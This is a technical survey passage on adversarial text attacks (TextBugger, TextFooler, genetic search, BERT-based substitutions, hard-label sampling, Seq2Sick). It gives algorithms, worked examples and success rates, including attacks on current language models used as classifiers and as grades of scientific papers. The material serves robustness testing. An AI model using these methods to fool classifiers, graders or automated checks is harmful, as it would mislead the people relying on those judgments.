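If the attack starts only from reviews that the classifier labels correctly, a success rate of 95.2% cuts the accuracy of logistic regression on IMDB from 82.1% to about 4%. The LSTM's accuracy falls to about 12%. The Rotten Tomatoes success rates for the two neural networks are uncertain, because a later table in the paper gives different values, 82.1% for the CNN and 88.2% for the LSTM. With those values, the LSTM would be easier to fool on snippets than the CNN.

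The gap between TextBugger and random changes is far too large for such discrepancies to matter. These classifiers relied on a few opinion words, and misspelling or replacing those words was usually enough to change the prediction.

The black-box tests covered ten commercial or public sentiment systems as they stood in 2018. On IMDB, TextBugger's success rate ranged from 65.7% on Mashape to 100% on Microsoft's and Amazon's services, with Google's at 70.1%. On Rotten Tomatoes, it ranged from 65.5% on fastText, a model Facebook had released, to 98.8% on IBM's Watson. The success rate of DeepWordBug, an earlier misspelling attack, ranged from 9.5% to 79.6% on IMDB. Li and colleagues attribute part of TextBugger's advantage to how it selects edits, since DeepWordBug picks its misspelling at random.

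Some of these systems were inaccurate before any attack. ParallelDots, for instance, labelled only 54.5% of the unchanged Rotten Tomatoes snippets correctly. It also had a third label, "neutral". Under TextBugger's stopping rule, a change from "negative" to "neutral" would count as a success, and that is easier to achieve than a change from "negative" to "positive".

Li and colleagues also found that inserted spaces were the most common successful edit against Microsoft's and Amazon's services, while Watson and fastText were more sensitive to replaced characters. A test with only one kind of typo could have ranked the services in the wrong order. On Wikipedia comments that raters had labelled as toxic or not, TextBugger succeeded 82.5% to 94.8% of the time in white-box tests and 58.2% to 82.1% against five other systems.

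### Reusing examples on another model

A tester who can't query the target model while building examples could build them on another model and submit only the finished texts to the target. Texts that fool both models are said to transfer. For the film reviews, Li and colleagues report transfer rates from 14.5% to 39.5%, far below the 80% to 95% success rates on the models they built the texts to fool. The highest transfer rate was for snippets altered to fool logistic regression and then sent to Microsoft's service.

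Texts built on the three other models fooled Amazon's service 19.0% to 25.1% of the time, but the service also mislabelled 24.7% of the unchanged IMDB reviews. If the transfer rate includes reviews that the service already got wrong, the changes may have had no effect. The description of the experiment leaves this unclear. For the rate to be meaningful, a tester should first submit the originals to the second model and keep only those it labels correctly.

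### What later tests found

Researchers still use TextBugger as a standard test. *Adversarial Defence without Adversarial Defence* (2025) evaluates its method with TextBugger and two other attacks, all from 2018 to 2020, in part because the TextAttack framework has limited support for newer ones. But TextAttack's version of TextBugger is a different program from the one Li and colleagues describe.

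| | Published algorithm (black-box) | TextAttack version |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking | Sentences first, then words by deletion | All words by deletion |
| Inserted spaces | Only in words of fewer than six characters | No upper limit on length |
| Replaced characters | Lookalikes and neighbouring keys | Lookalikes |
| Replaced words | Five nearest GloVe neighbours | Up to five neighbours, using counter-fitted embeddings |
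| Common words such as "the" | No stated exemption | Never changed |
| Similarity too low | The search ends | The program rejects that candidate and continues |

The substitution code in TextAttack draws on the work of Mrkšić and colleagues, so it is less likely to propose an antonym. The new stopping rule also removes the worst of the early failures. However, the ranking omits the sentence step and so loses the saving in queries. A result for "TextBugger" is hard to compare with the 2018 figures unless the paper names the implementation.

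A limit on queries can greatly reduce TextBugger's success rate. Liu and colleagues allowed it 100 queries per text. On IMDB it succeeded 13.6% of the time against BERT, a 2018 language model that many classifiers build on, and 16.4% against an LSTM. On Rotten Tomatoes the rates were 45.9% and 62.0%. (The same figures reappear in a different order among the paper's results for Yelp reviews, so one set may be a copying error.) An attack that deletes every word in turn would need over 200 queries to rank the words in an average IMDB review, which may be why TextBugger succeeded less often on those longer texts. The low rate against the LSTM therefore doesn't mean that LSTMs had become robust since 2018.

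TextBugger's success rate against Google's service fell from 70.1% in the 2018 test to 17.5% in this one, which used 100 Yelp reviews. The reviews, the query limit and presumably the service itself were all different, so the drop doesn't show that the classifier improved. SEP-Attack, Liu and colleagues' method, fooled the same service on 75.3% of the reviews with only ten queries each, after preparing its texts on four other models. An attack can score low because it ran out of queries.

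Misspellings remain a problem for newer models, even though these usually split an unfamiliar word into known pieces instead of discarding it as "unknown". *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026) tested DeepWordBug's misspellings and TextFooler's synonyms on a classifier that judges long answers to questions and is built on ModernBERT, a recent successor to BERT. Misspellings changed the classifier's prediction in 25% of cases and synonyms in 15.6%. On the same altered texts, GPT-4o's performance fell by about 10% with the misspellings and 3% with the synonyms.

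The most recent evidence comes from *DecisionRobust* (Lan, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which tested six decision models in October 2026. These models read an instruction and a text and return a choice, a yes-or-no judgement or a score. The attacks, which included DeepWordBug and TextFooler but not TextBugger, used the confidence scores of one model, Jev, to alter the texts. For 69.7% of the texts, at least one altered version fooled Jev. The same versions caused errors in the other five models for between 38.9% and 51.9% of the texts.

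Lan and colleagues then had two separate language models answer the altered texts without seeing the correct answers, and counted a success only if both still gave the original answer. Jev's figure fell to 36.6%, and the others to between 12.5% and 22.5%. This check on the label, which TextBugger's similarity threshold doesn't provide, removed nearly half of the apparent successes on Jev. It can also remove fair examples, when a misspelling fools one of the checkers.

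Film reviews were among the harder cases. On 50 short review sentences, the checked success rate was 73.5% against Jev and between 16.7% and 38.8% against the other models when they had to choose a label. These rates count an attack as successful if any one of many attempts works, so they aren't comparable with TextBugger's rates, which come from a single search. But they show that small changes to a film review could still reverse a current model's answer in late 2026.

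## Choosing substitutions, a search method and a toolkit

TextBugger combines a set of edits with a method for searching through them, and a tester can replace either part. Most later attacks on classifiers swap whole words, which avoids visible typos, but a badly chosen word can change the text's meaning. The number of valid examples therefore depends heavily on where the replacement words come from.

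### Where the replacement words come from

The genetic attack and TextFooler choose substitutes from counter-fitted embeddings, which push antonyms apart. The genetic attack, introduced in *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples* (Alzantot, Sharma and colleagues, 2018), starts with a word's eight nearest neighbours and uses a language model to keep the four that best fit the surrounding text. In one negative review, it changed "terrible acting" to "horrific acting" and "kids" to "youngsters". These and other swaps moved the classifier from 78% confidence in "negative" to 60% confidence in "positive".

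TextFooler, introduced by Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019) in *Is BERT Really Robust?*, considers more words, taking up to 50 neighbours with a cosine similarity above 0.7. It drops those that are a different part of speech and those that lower the sentence-encoder similarity too far. The paper's description compares each changed text with the original, but its pseudocode compares it with the previous version. A text can then drift far from the original in small steps, so a reimplementation should compare with the original.

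Counter-fitted embeddings still have only one vector per word, and the typical error is a synonym for the wrong sense of the word. Jin and colleagues report that "shows the ransom money" became "testify the ransom money". Part-of-speech checks also fail on ambiguous words. For example, "is biking" became "is motorcycle".

PWWS, short for Probability Weighted Word Saliency, uses a dictionary instead. According to *Semantic Stealth* (2024), it collects every synonym that the lexical database WordNet lists for a word and picks the one that shifts the classifier's probability most. It then ranks the words to change by multiplying each one's shift by its saliency, a measure of how much the prediction depends on that word. This avoids a weakness of ranking by deletion, which can put a word first even if none of its synonyms has any effect. But WordNet lists synonyms for every sense of a word. Because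 a plot can also be a piece of ground, "The plot is dull" could become "The patch is dull", which is no longer about a film. PWWS also has no language model to reject words that don't fit. In *Defense against Adversarial Attacks in NLP via Dirichlet Neighborhood Ensemble* (2020), such a filter removed about 65% of the genetic attack's candidates on average.

A masked language model such as BERT, which is trained to fill in hidden words, proposes substitutes that fit the sentence but may change its meaning. *BAE* (Garg and Ramakrishnan, 2020) gives the example "the food was good". If the attack hides "good", the model may suggest "bad", which is just as grammatical but reverses the review. An attack that looks for words that lower the classifier's confidence will tend to pick such reversals.

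Three attacks from 2020 handle this risk differently:

- **BAE** hides a word, takes the model's 50 best suggestions, and keeps those that are the same part of speech and leave the sentence-encoder similarity at 0.8 or more. It can also insert a word next to an existing one.
- **BERT-Attack** leaves the original word visible while the model makes its suggestions. Li, Ma and colleagues (2020), in *BERT-ATTACK*, explain that with "cat" hidden in "I like the cat", "dog" would fit equally well. For sentiment tasks they also remove antonyms with a dictionary, because BERT doesn't separate them from synonyms.
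- **CLARE** can replace a word, insert one, or merge two into one at any position. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Contextualized Perturbation for Textual Adversarial Attack*, require each new word to be probable in context and the whole text to stay similar to the original.

Inserting and merging words can also change the meaning. "I highly recommend" makes a stronger claim than "I recommend", and merging "New York" into "York" names a different city. Neither change affects a sentiment label, but a label that depends on the place might change. Sentence-encoder similarity does not reliably catch these errors. Garg and Ramakrishnan found that combining insertion with replacement raised the average similarity, although readers recognised the original sentiment slightly less often.

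A large language model can also rewrite the whole text. *From Insight to Exploit* (Sultana, Rashid and colleagues, November 2025) describes a system that combines several language models. One explains the classifier's decision, others plan and write a new version, and another scores its similarity to the original. The system repeats this for up to eight rounds.

Such rewrites can read well, but they tend to soften the text. If "The acting is awful" becomes "The acting takes some getting used to", the classifier's new label may be correct. Sultana and colleagues saw this softening when they inspected their results, as well as rewrites that added invented events and still got high similarity scores. A tester using this method needs readers, or at least a separate model, to label the rewrites without seeing the originals.

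### Greedy and genetic search on one sentence

Suppose a classifier is 94% confident that "The story is dull and the jokes are weak" is negative. (All the confidences in this example are invented.)

TextFooler uses a greedy search, which settles one word at a time and never goes back. Like TextBugger, it ranks the words by deletion, which puts "dull" first, followed by "weak", "jokes" and "story". It skips common words such as "the". Replacing "dull" with "boring" lowers the confidence to 0.93, with "dreary" to 0.80 and with "flat" to 0.74. None changes the label, so TextFooler keeps "flat" and moves on to the next word. "Flimsy" for "weak" then lowers the confidence to 0.57, "gags" for "jokes" to 0.54 and "tale" for "story" to 0.52. The attack fails because the label still hasn't changed and there are no words left to replace.

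If several candidates change the label, TextFooler chooses the one with the highest sentence-encoder similarity. TextBugger always chooses the edit that most reduces the classifier's confidence in the original label, so TextFooler's rule is better at preserving meaning for the last word it changes.

A genetic algorithm keeps a population of changed texts and combines them. Alzantot and colleagues use 60 texts, but this example uses four. To create each text, the program picks a word at random, favouring words with more close neighbours, and swaps in the replacement that most raises the classifier's confidence in "positive".

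| Change to the original | Confidence in "positive" | Chance of becoming a parent |
|---|---|---|
| dull → flat | 0.26 | 43% |
| weak → feeble | 0.17 | 28% |
| jokes → gags | 0.09 | 15% |
| story → tale | 0.08 | 13% |

The best text passes unchanged into the next generation. To fill the other places, the program draws pairs of parents, favoring better texts, and builds each child by taking every word at random from one parent or the other. The "feeble" and "gags" texts have a one-in-four chance of producing "The story is dull and the gags are feeble". The program then changes one more word in the child. If it picks "dull", it tries the candidates again, and "dreary" might work better here than "flat" and raise "positive" to 0.54. That would change the label, with the result "The story is dreary and the gags are feeble." Greedy search couldn't reach that sentence because it had already chosen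 "flat".

(The published attack limits changes to 20% of a review's words. The example ignores the limit, which would allow only one change in a sentence this short.)

Searching more widely takes many more queries. With the published settings, each new text needs up to four queries to choose a word and one to score the result, so a full run of 20 generations takes about 60 × 5 × 20 = 6,000 queries. For the same nine-word sentence, greedy search needs at most 210: one for the original, nine for the deletions and 50 for each of the four content words.

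### What the controlled comparison found

Alzantot and colleagues compared their genetic search with a simpler greedy search that made the same kind of replacements one at a time. On IMDB reviews, the greedy search succeeded 52% of the time and the genetic search 97%. That gap exaggerates the value of genetic search, because the greedy search picked the words to change at random. Greedy search is far stronger when it ranks the words first. TextFooler, which does this, cut BERT's accuracy on Rotten Tomatoes sentences from 86.0% to 11.5%. When Jin and colleagues removed the ranking and changed the same share of words, accuracy fell only to 68.3%.

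They also reported a higher success rate on IMDB for TextFooler (99.7%) than for the genetic attack (97.0%) or TextBugger (86.7%). But the figures for the other two attacks are identical to those in their original papers. TextBugger's was a white-box result on a different LSTM, and Alzantot and colleagues had limited their reviews to 100 words. The comparison therefore reflects differences in models, texts and constraints as well as in search.

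Morris and colleagues separated the effect of the search method from that of the constraints. They ran both search methods against the same BERT classifier on 1,000 Rotten Tomatoes sentences, first with TextFooler's constraints and then with a stricter set they had tuned to readers' judgements.

| Constraints | Search | Success rate | Words changed | Queries per text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler's | Greedy | 91.1% | 18.9% | 77 |
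| TextFooler's | Genetic | 95.0% | 17.2% | 3,226 |
| Strict | Greedy | 10.6% | 11.1% | 27 |
| Strict | Genetic | 12.0% | 11.0% | 4,432 |

Genetic search did better under both sets of constraints, so TextFooler's published lead can't have come from its search. Its constraints were looser. Morris and colleagues give the minimum similarity between swapped words as 0.5 for TextFooler and 0.75 for the genetic attack. (Jin and colleagues' paper says 0.7 for TextFooler, so the program that people run may differ from the description.)

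The constraints mattered far more than the search method. Changing the search method gained 3.9 points under the loose constraints and 1.4 under the strict ones, and with about 1,000 sentences a gap of 1.4 points could easily be chance. Tightening the constraints lost more than 80 points with either method. Greedy search is the better default for most tests, because genetic search needed about 42 times as many queries under the loose constraints and over 160 times as many under the strict ones. Genetic search is more useful when the tester can make many queries and wants stronger evidence that no valid example exists. Researchers still develop it, as in *Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text* (2026).

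Similarly, when Li, Zhang and colleagues added a fluency filter to TextFooler without changing its search, the attack's success rate on Yelp restaurant reviews fell from 77.0% to 34.0%.

Constraints may also explain why studies disagree about how well BERT's suggestions work for attacking a BERT classifier. Garg and Ramakrishnan found that BAE's replacements lowered the classifier's accuracy on IMDB less than TextFooler's did, to 46% rather than 32%. They suspect that BERT's suggestions barely disturb a classifier built from the same model. But Li, Ma and colleagues found that BERT-Attack lowered accuracy slightly more than TextFooler, to 11.4% rather than 13.6%. BAE requires a sentence-encoder similarity of 0.8, while BERT-Attack's successful examples on news articles average only 0.63, so BERT-Attack accepts many texts that BAE would reject.

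The same attack can have very different success rates on the same kind of data. On AG News, a set of short news items in four categories, TextFooler's success rate is 86.7% when calculated from Jin and colleagues' accuracy figures. When Li, Zhang and colleagues ran the original program against their own BERT classifier, it succeeded 56.1% of the time. BERT-Attack succeeded 63.4% of the time in their experiment, compared with 88.7% when calculated from the figures in its own paper. CLARE's success rate in the same experiment was 79.1%, well above both rivals but below the rates from their own papers.

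Testers should therefore change one part at a time. To compare two search methods, they should fix the model, the texts, the candidate words, the constraints and the number of queries. To measure a constraint's effect, they should keep the search method and change only that constraint.

### TextAttack and OpenAttack

TextAttack makes such comparisons practical because a tester can swap each of an attack's four parts separately. The table shows the genetic attack as *TextAttack* configures it, alongside TextFooler as Jin and colleagues describe it.

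| Part | Genetic attack | TextFooler |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Any wrong label | Any wrong label |
| Transformation | Up to 8 neighbours in counter-fitted embeddings | Up to 50 neighbours in counter-fitted embeddings |
| Constraints | At most 20% of words changed; a maximum distance between swapped words; only the four words that best fit the context; no word changed twice | A minimum similarity between swapped words; same part of speech; a minimum sentence-encoder similarity |
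| Search | Genetic, with 60 texts and up to 20 generations | Greedy, after ranking the words by deletion |

Morris and colleagues used TextAttack to replace TextFooler's search method with the genetic search. A tester can also swap in a new constraint or attach a model built with any deep-learning library. *OpenFact at CheckThat! 2024* (2024) reports that TextAttack includes 16 ready-made attacks and 82 trained models.

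TextAttack's ready-made attacks, called recipes, don't all match the papers they are named after. The genetic recipe uses the published population size, number of generations, number of candidates and limit on changed words, but the TextBugger recipe departs from its paper in the ways already listed. Continuing after a rejected change should raise the success rate, while removing antonyms should lower it and make more of the examples valid. If a new method beats "TextBugger" by ten points, part of that lead might therefore come from which version was used in the comparison.

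OpenAttack, released in 2021, is the main alternative to TextAttack. *A Survey of Adversarial Defences and Robustness in NLP* (2022) lists 15 attacks in it, which change characters, words or whole sentences. It works with English and Chinese and can run several processes at once, which helps with slow attacks. *Human-in-the-Loop Generation of Adversarial Texts* (2024) describes TextAttack's design as stricter and OpenAttack's as more flexible. TextAttack is better for isolating the effect of one part of an attack, and OpenAttack for trying a ready-made sentence-level attack. Both are mainly for classifiers, but there are separate tools for finding names in text (SeqAttack) and for question answering (RobustQA).

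### Searching without confidence scores

Greedy ranking and genetic search both need confidence scores, which the hard-label setting doesn't provide. *Generating Natural Language Attacks in a Hard Label Black Box Setting* (2020) instead replaces randomly chosen words with synonyms until the label changes, then restores as many of the original words as it can while keeping the wrong label. For instance, it might change "tale" back to "story" in "The tale is dreary and the gags are feeble". A genetic search then looks for wrongly labelled texts that are closer to the original.

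In July 2026, Guo, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *LBA*, described an attack that uses the same random start but replaces the genetic search with sampling. At each step, it picks one of the changed words, swaps in another synonym, and decides whether the new text x′ is promising enough to spend a query on. Its score for x′ relative to the current text x is

α = min(1, [π(x′) · g(x | x′)] / [π(x) · g(x′ | x)])

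The function π multiplies two estimates. One is how often changes at that position have gone with a wrong label so far, and the other is the quality of the text. The quality estimate combines sentence-encoder similarity, the share of words changed, grammar and fluency. The function g adjusts for how likely the search is to move from one text to the other. The attack queries the model if α exceeds a random number, so it sometimes tries an unpromising text, and it can return to a word it has already changed. (As printed, the fluency term adds to the score when a text becomes less fluent. This looks like a sign error that anyone rebuilding the attack should check.)

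With 50 queries per Rotten Tomatoes sentence, Guo and colleagues' method fooled BERT 90.7% of the time. The four older hard-label attacks in the comparison had the same success rate because all five used the same random start. Guo and colleagues' method produced better texts, changing 14.0% of the words, compared with 21.6% to 31.0% for the others. On IMDB, with 400 queries, it changed 4.2%, compared with 14.1% to 22.9%.

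Although TextFooler did get confidence scores, it succeeded only 13.7% of the time with 50 queries. It uses about 20 of those queries to rank the words, and it has to keep the sentence-encoder similarity above a threshold throughout. The random start has no such threshold and can change as many words as it needs, so the comparison again mixes the effects of search and constraints. Readers gave the original label to only 70.4% of the new method's Rotten Tomatoes examples when it had 100 queries, so many of its apparent successes may not be errors by the model.

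### Current language models as classifiers

Guo and colleagues also tested three large language models as classifiers, using their smallest query limits. The table adds their BERT results for comparison.

| Model | Rotten Tomatoes, 50 queries: success | Words changed | Yelp, 200 queries: success | Words changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 90.7% | 14.0% | 97.1% | 8.2% |
| Vicuna 7B | 96.6% | 11.4% | 74.7% | 9.8% |
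| Llama 2 7B | 89.6% | 14.9% | 63.1% | 12.9% |
| GPT-4o mini variant | 71.7% | 19.8% | 50.7% | 22.3% |

The GPT-4o variant was the hardest to fool, and successful examples against it needed the most changes. Replacing 22.3% of the words in a Yelp review of average length means changing more than 30 words, and few readers would take the result for an ordinary review. The success rates measure how easily random synonyms change a model's answer, not how often the answer is wrong.

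Sultana and colleagues got almost the opposite result for small edits. An earlier method they tested, in which a language model follows fixed instructions to add typos, swap synonyms or paraphrase, fooled GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B on at most 1.2% of texts in any of five datasets. Their own system of cooperating models fooled GPT-4o on 47% to 97% of texts, though softened rewrites inflate those figures. Guo and colleagues used different tasks and models, but the amount of searching also differed. The fixed instructions did not adapt to the target model's responses, while the more successful attacks tried again after each failure. A large model may handle an arbitrary typo or synonym well but still fail on one found by a search. Testing with one round of random edits can therefore make a current model look more robust than it is.

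A tester can also use a small model to choose which words to change and send only the finished texts to the large one. Chrabąszcz, Lorenc and Seweryn (2025) did this in Polish in *Evaluating LLMs Robustness in Less Resourced Languages with Proxy Models*. They trained a small classifier, used it to find the most important words, and replaced those with typos or related words. On shop reviews rated from one to five, typos from neighbouring keys changed 34.6% of Llama 3.1 8B's correct answers, 17.5% of Mistral 7B's and 19.6% of those from the Polish model Bielik. Related words changed 22.1%, 10.3% and 14.5%. On all five of their datasets, these typos did more damage to each model than related words.

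The success rates for shop reviews include changes from one star to two, a much smaller error than mistaking praise for criticism. On hotel and medical reviews, the same typos succeeded 5.1% of the time against Llama and 2.8% against Mistral, but 30.2% against Bielik. The attack never adapted to the large models, so a search aimed directly at them would probably find more errors.

Scores raise a similar difficulty. In *Breaking the Reviewer*, Lin, Chen and colleagues (2025) ran TextFooler, BERT-Attack and misspelling attacks on language models that grade scientific papers, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B. A full paper is too long to search word by word, so they edited only passages that the model had echoed in its own review. They found that simple changes could distort the grades, and counted an attack as successful if the total over all the graded aspects rose by at least one point.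 Because a language model may grade the same text slightly differently each time, a tester should first grade the unchanged text several times, then count only shifts larger than that variation.

Most of these models are much weaker than the strongest ones of late 2026. The October 2026 tests by Lan and colleagues are more current and support the same conclusion.

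## Testing a translator or summariser by optimisation: Seq2Sick

The attacks on classifiers described so far try out replacements and keep the ones that work. A tester with white-box access to a translator or summariser can instead write the goal as a function of the source's embeddings and minimise it with gradients, moving every word at once. Cheng and colleagues built Seq2Sick on this idea, and *Targeted Adversarial Attacks against Neural Machine Translation* (2023) still used it as a baseline five years later. The published description of Seq2Sick contains several errors that would stop a rebuilt version from working, so each part needs checking.

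### The quantity to minimise

A source of N words enters the model as N embeddings, which together form X. Seq2Sick adds a change δ, made up of one vector δᵢ for each word, and looks for the δ that minimises

L(X + δ) + λ · R(δ)

The loss L is high while the attack is failing and falls as the attack gets closer to its goal. R measures the size of the change, and λ sets the weight of R. A smaller λ makes the attack more likely to succeed but alters the source more. A word stays the same if its δᵢ is zero.

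The choice of L depends on the goal. The non-overlapping attack requires a new word at every position of the output. Let sₜ be the word that originally stood at position t, and zₜ(y) the logit that the model now gives to word y there. The loss has one term per position:

L = Σₜ max{ −ε, zₜ(sₜ) − max_{y≠sₜ} zₜ(y) }

Suppose the original word has a logit of 5.0 at one position and the next-highest word has 3.5. The model still picks the original word, and the position adds 5.0 − 3.5 = 1.5 to the loss. At another position, the original word's logit has dropped to 2.0 and the highest logit among the other words has reached 3.0. The difference is −1.0, but with ε = 0.5 the position adds −0.5 to the loss.

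Without that floor, a huge margin at one position could make up for failure at another. Once a position reaches −ε, it stops contributing to the gradient, which then comes only from positions still above −ε. A larger ε requires a larger margin at each position, which makes success more likely but takes more iterations.

### Forcing chosen words into the output

For a targeted attack with one keyword k, the difference runs the other way, and only the most promising position counts:

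L = minₜ max{ −ε, max_{y≠k} zₜ(y) − zₜ(k) }

If the keyword's score is 4.0 below the leading word's at position 1 and 0.7 below it at position 3, the loss is 0.7 and the search works on position 3, so the tester doesn't have to decide where the keyword should go. With several keywords, the loss is the sum of their losses, and the attack succeeds only if all of them appear.

Two keywords can end up competing for one position. Suppose a tester wants "police" and "arrest" in a summary, and the logits at the two most promising positions are as follows (with ε = 0):

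| Position | "police" | "arrest" | Best other word |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6.0 | 5.8 | 4.0 |
| 5 | 4.5 | 4.0 | 7.0 |

"Police" leads at position 2, so its loss is 0. "Arrest" trails by 0.2 there and by 3.0 at position 5, so its loss is 0.2. The total of 0.2 is misleadingly low because position 2 can hold only one word. If "arrest" gains a little there, it replaces "police".

A mask solves this by excluding any position where another keyword already has the highest score. The loss for "arrest" then comes from position 5, where it is 3.0, so the search starts working on the right position.

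The mask comes from *Attacking Visual Language Grounding with Adversarial Examples* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2017), which used nearly the same loss to force words into image captions. That paper's formula masks a position for a keyword only if a different keyword has the highest score there. The formula in the Seq2Sick paper masks the position if any keyword has the highest score, including the one whose loss it is computing. In the example, this would mask position 2 for "police" as well. The loss for "police" would rise from 0 to 2.5, the gap at position 5, and the search would push for a second "police" there, in the position needed for "arrest". Anyone rebuilding the attack should use the earlier formula.

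The logits at each position also depend on the words the decoder has already produced, and these change during the search. Chen, Zhang and colleagues first feed the decoder the original caption, then regenerate the caption after a set number of iterations and feed the decoder the new one. The Seq2Sick paper doesn't specify how its program handles this, but the same procedure would work.

### Getting back to real words

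The optimisation described so far can produce vectors that don't correspond to words. The simplest remedy is to minimise the loss without constraining the vectors, then round each one to the nearest word. This approach never produced the target keywords in 100 attempts on news sentences. Rounding can fail in two ways. A vector that has moved less than halfway to any other word returns to the original word, which undoes the change. A vector that has moved further will probably be far from any word, because even a large vocabulary is sparse in 300 dimensions, and the nearest word may affect the model quite differently. Rounding happens after the search has finished, so the search can't correct these errors.

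Seq2Sick therefore projects at every step, replacing each vector with the nearest word embedding before computing the next gradient. That gradient describes how the model responds to an actual sequence of words.

The second measure limits how many words change. The usual penalty in work on images is the squared length of the change, which favours many small moves. Moving one word by 1.0 costs 1.0, while moving ten words by 0.1 each costs only 10 × 0.01 = 0.1. Cheng and colleagues found that almost every word ended up with a nonzero change under this penalty. They use the group lasso instead, which adds up the lengths without squaring them:

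R(δ) = Σᵢ ‖δᵢ‖

Both solutions now have a penalty of 1.0, so spreading the change out no longer reduces it. The numbers in a word's vector form one group, which stays or goes to zero as a whole. Setting individual numbers to zero would be useless, since a word with a single altered number has still moved.

The program applies this penalty through a shrinkage step. With step size η and penalty weight λ₁, the threshold is ηλ₁, and each vector changes as follows:

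δᵢ ← (1 − ηλ₁ / ‖δᵢ‖) · δᵢ if ‖δᵢ‖ > ηλ₁, and δᵢ ← 0 otherwise

For example, if a word has δᵢ = (0.3, 0.4), the vector's length is 0.5. A threshold of 0.2 scales the vector by 1 − 0.2/0.5 = 0.6, which shrinks it to (0.18, 0.24). A threshold of 0.6 exceeds the vector's length, so the vector becomes zero and the word does not change.

A move that survives the shrinkage may still leave the word unchanged. Suppose the original word is at (1.0, 1.0) and the shrunken move takes it to (1.18, 1.24), which is 0.3 away. If another word lies at (1.3, 1.4), it is 0.2 from the new point, and the projection picks it. If the closest alternative lies at (1.6, 1.8), it is 0.7 from the new point, and the projection restores the original.

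The shrinkage also lets Seq2Sick select words without ranking them. Every δᵢ starts at zero, so after the first gradient step its length is η times the length of that word's gradient. This length exceeds the threshold only if the gradient is longer than λ₁. The shrinkage therefore immediately resets δᵢ to zero for words with little influence on the loss, while the other words can change at the same time.

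The third measure, which the paper calls gradient regularisation, has nothing to do with the size of the gradient. It adds a penalty on the distance from each vector to the nearest real word w:

λ₂ Σᵢ min_w ‖xᵢ + δᵢ − w‖

This penalty should keep the search out of empty regions, where projection does the most damage. But the paper also requires every vector to be a real word, and at a real word the distance is zero. The penalty can therefore only have an effect between projections, for example if the program takes several gradient steps before each one. The published paper announces experiments on the importance of projection, group lasso and this penalty but gives no results from them, so it is unclear how much the penalty helps.

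### The algorithm in working order

The steps below put the parts in the usual order for a group lasso.

1. Run the model on the source, record the output, and set every δᵢ to zero.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with one backward pass.
3. Subtract η times the gradient from δ.
4. Shrink each δᵢ by the threshold, setting the short ones to zero.
5. Replace each resulting vector with the nearest word embedding in the model's vocabulary.
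6. Generate a full output from the new source. If it meets the goal, save the text.
7. Return to step 2 until the iterations run out, then keep the saved text with the fewest changes.

The printed pseudocode differs in ways that would break the search. It sets each δᵢ to zero before testing whether its length exceeds the threshold, so the length never does, and every iteration erases the progress of the previous one. It also adds the gradient instead of subtracting it, which raises the loss. Finally, it returns the text from the last iteration without checking for success during the search.

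Even a correct loop can get stuck. If the gradient steps are too small to move any vector closer to a new word than to its current one, projection undoes them and the next iteration repeats the last one exactly. *TransFool* (Sadrizadeh, Dolamic and Frossard, 2023) describes a related problem, in which the search cycles among sentences it has already visited. Its method lets the vectors keep moving between words and accepts a projection only when it gives a sentence the search hasn't produced before.

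Most of the computing time goes into step 5, which compares every vector with the whole vocabulary. Approximate nearest-neighbour methods can speed this up. Seq2Sick needs no outside embeddings such as GloVe, because it searches among the model's own. But Sadrizadeh and colleagues point out that a translator's embeddings capture word similarity poorly. The nearest word in that space may therefore be a bad substitute.

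TextAttack's Seq2Sick recipe differs from the published method, so its success rates aren't results for that method. The recipe is a greedy, black-box attack that doesn't use gradient descent. It ranks words by replacing each with a marker for an unknown word, then tries up to 50 neighbours for each. By default, it aims for non-overlapping output. It leaves common words alone and never changes a word twice. Its only limit on the overall change is an edit distance of 30 characters, which is enough to replace all three content words in "A child is splashing in the water".

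### Results on LSTM models

Cheng and colleagues tested a summariser on three sets of news sentences (Gigaword, DUC2003 and DUC2004) and an English-to-German translator on image captions. Both were word-level LSTMs, the summariser trained on 380,000 pairs of texts and the translator on 453,000. They picked the keywords at random from the output vocabulary, leaving out common words such as "the". The table gives the success rate for each goal, with the average number of changed words in brackets.

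| Goal | Gigaword (30.1 words per source) | DUC2003 (35.5 words) | DUC2004 (35.6 words) | Translation (11.5 words) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New word at every position | 86.0% (2.17) | 85.2% (2.90) | 84.2% (2.50) | 89.4% (3.5) |
| One keyword | 99.8% (2.04) | 99.6% (2.25) | 99.6% (2.21) | 100.0% (1.8) |
| Two keywords | 96.5% (4.96) | 87.6% (5.57) | 87.8% (5.1) | 91.0% (4.0) |
| Three keywords | 43.0% (8.86) | 38.3% (9.35) | 37.4% (9.3) | 69.6% (5.3) |

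The paper's abstract claims high success rates from changing fewer than three words, but this holds only for one-keyword attacks and non-overlapping summaries.

The number of changed words also understates how much the translation attacks alter the source, because captions are so short. An average of 3.5 changed words is 30% of an average caption, and with three keywords the share is 46%. BLEU scores between the original and altered sources, where 1 means identical, also show larger changes in translation. They are around 0.8 for non-overlapping attacks on the summariser, but 0.349 for the same goal in translation and 0.205 for three keywords. The 69.6% success rate with three keywords therefore comes mostly from captions in which about half the words were changed.

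Random keywords are a reasonable way to measure how much control an attack has over the output. But they don't measure how often a small edit causes a particular harmful mistake, such as turning "helps" into "arrests" (an illustration, not a result of the attack). Someone testing for such mistakes should choose a keyword for each sentence that would produce one.

The same attack did worse on a Transformer, with a one-keyword success rate that Cheng and colleagues put 17% lower.

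### Outputs that differ without being wrong

Seq2Sick describes its non-overlapping attack as producing an output that shares no words with the original, but its experiments used a weaker test, which only required the two outputs to differ at every position. One inserted word can be enough to pass it. If "floods on yangtze river continue" became "severe floods on yangtze river continue", every original word would shift one place, so all five positions would differ and the attack would count as a success, even though the new summary is just as good.

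None of the published examples is quite that extreme, but several outputs share words with the originals. In one, the summary changed from "asia 's leaders are a man of the world" to "a vision for the world", which shares three of its five words with the original. The original summary was also nonsense. The source describes the Malaysian prime minister Mahathir Mohamad as a man with a bold vision for his country, and the second summary is arguably closer to that.

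In another example, a report said that Slobodan Milosevic, then president of Yugoslavia, had ordered most of his army units back to barracks and might well avoid an attack by NATO. Seq2Sick replaced "ordered" with "jean-sebastien", and the summary changed from "milosevic orders army back to barracks" to "nato may not attack kosovo". The new summary covers a different part of the report, but the report still supports it, apart from some vagueness about where the attack would take place.

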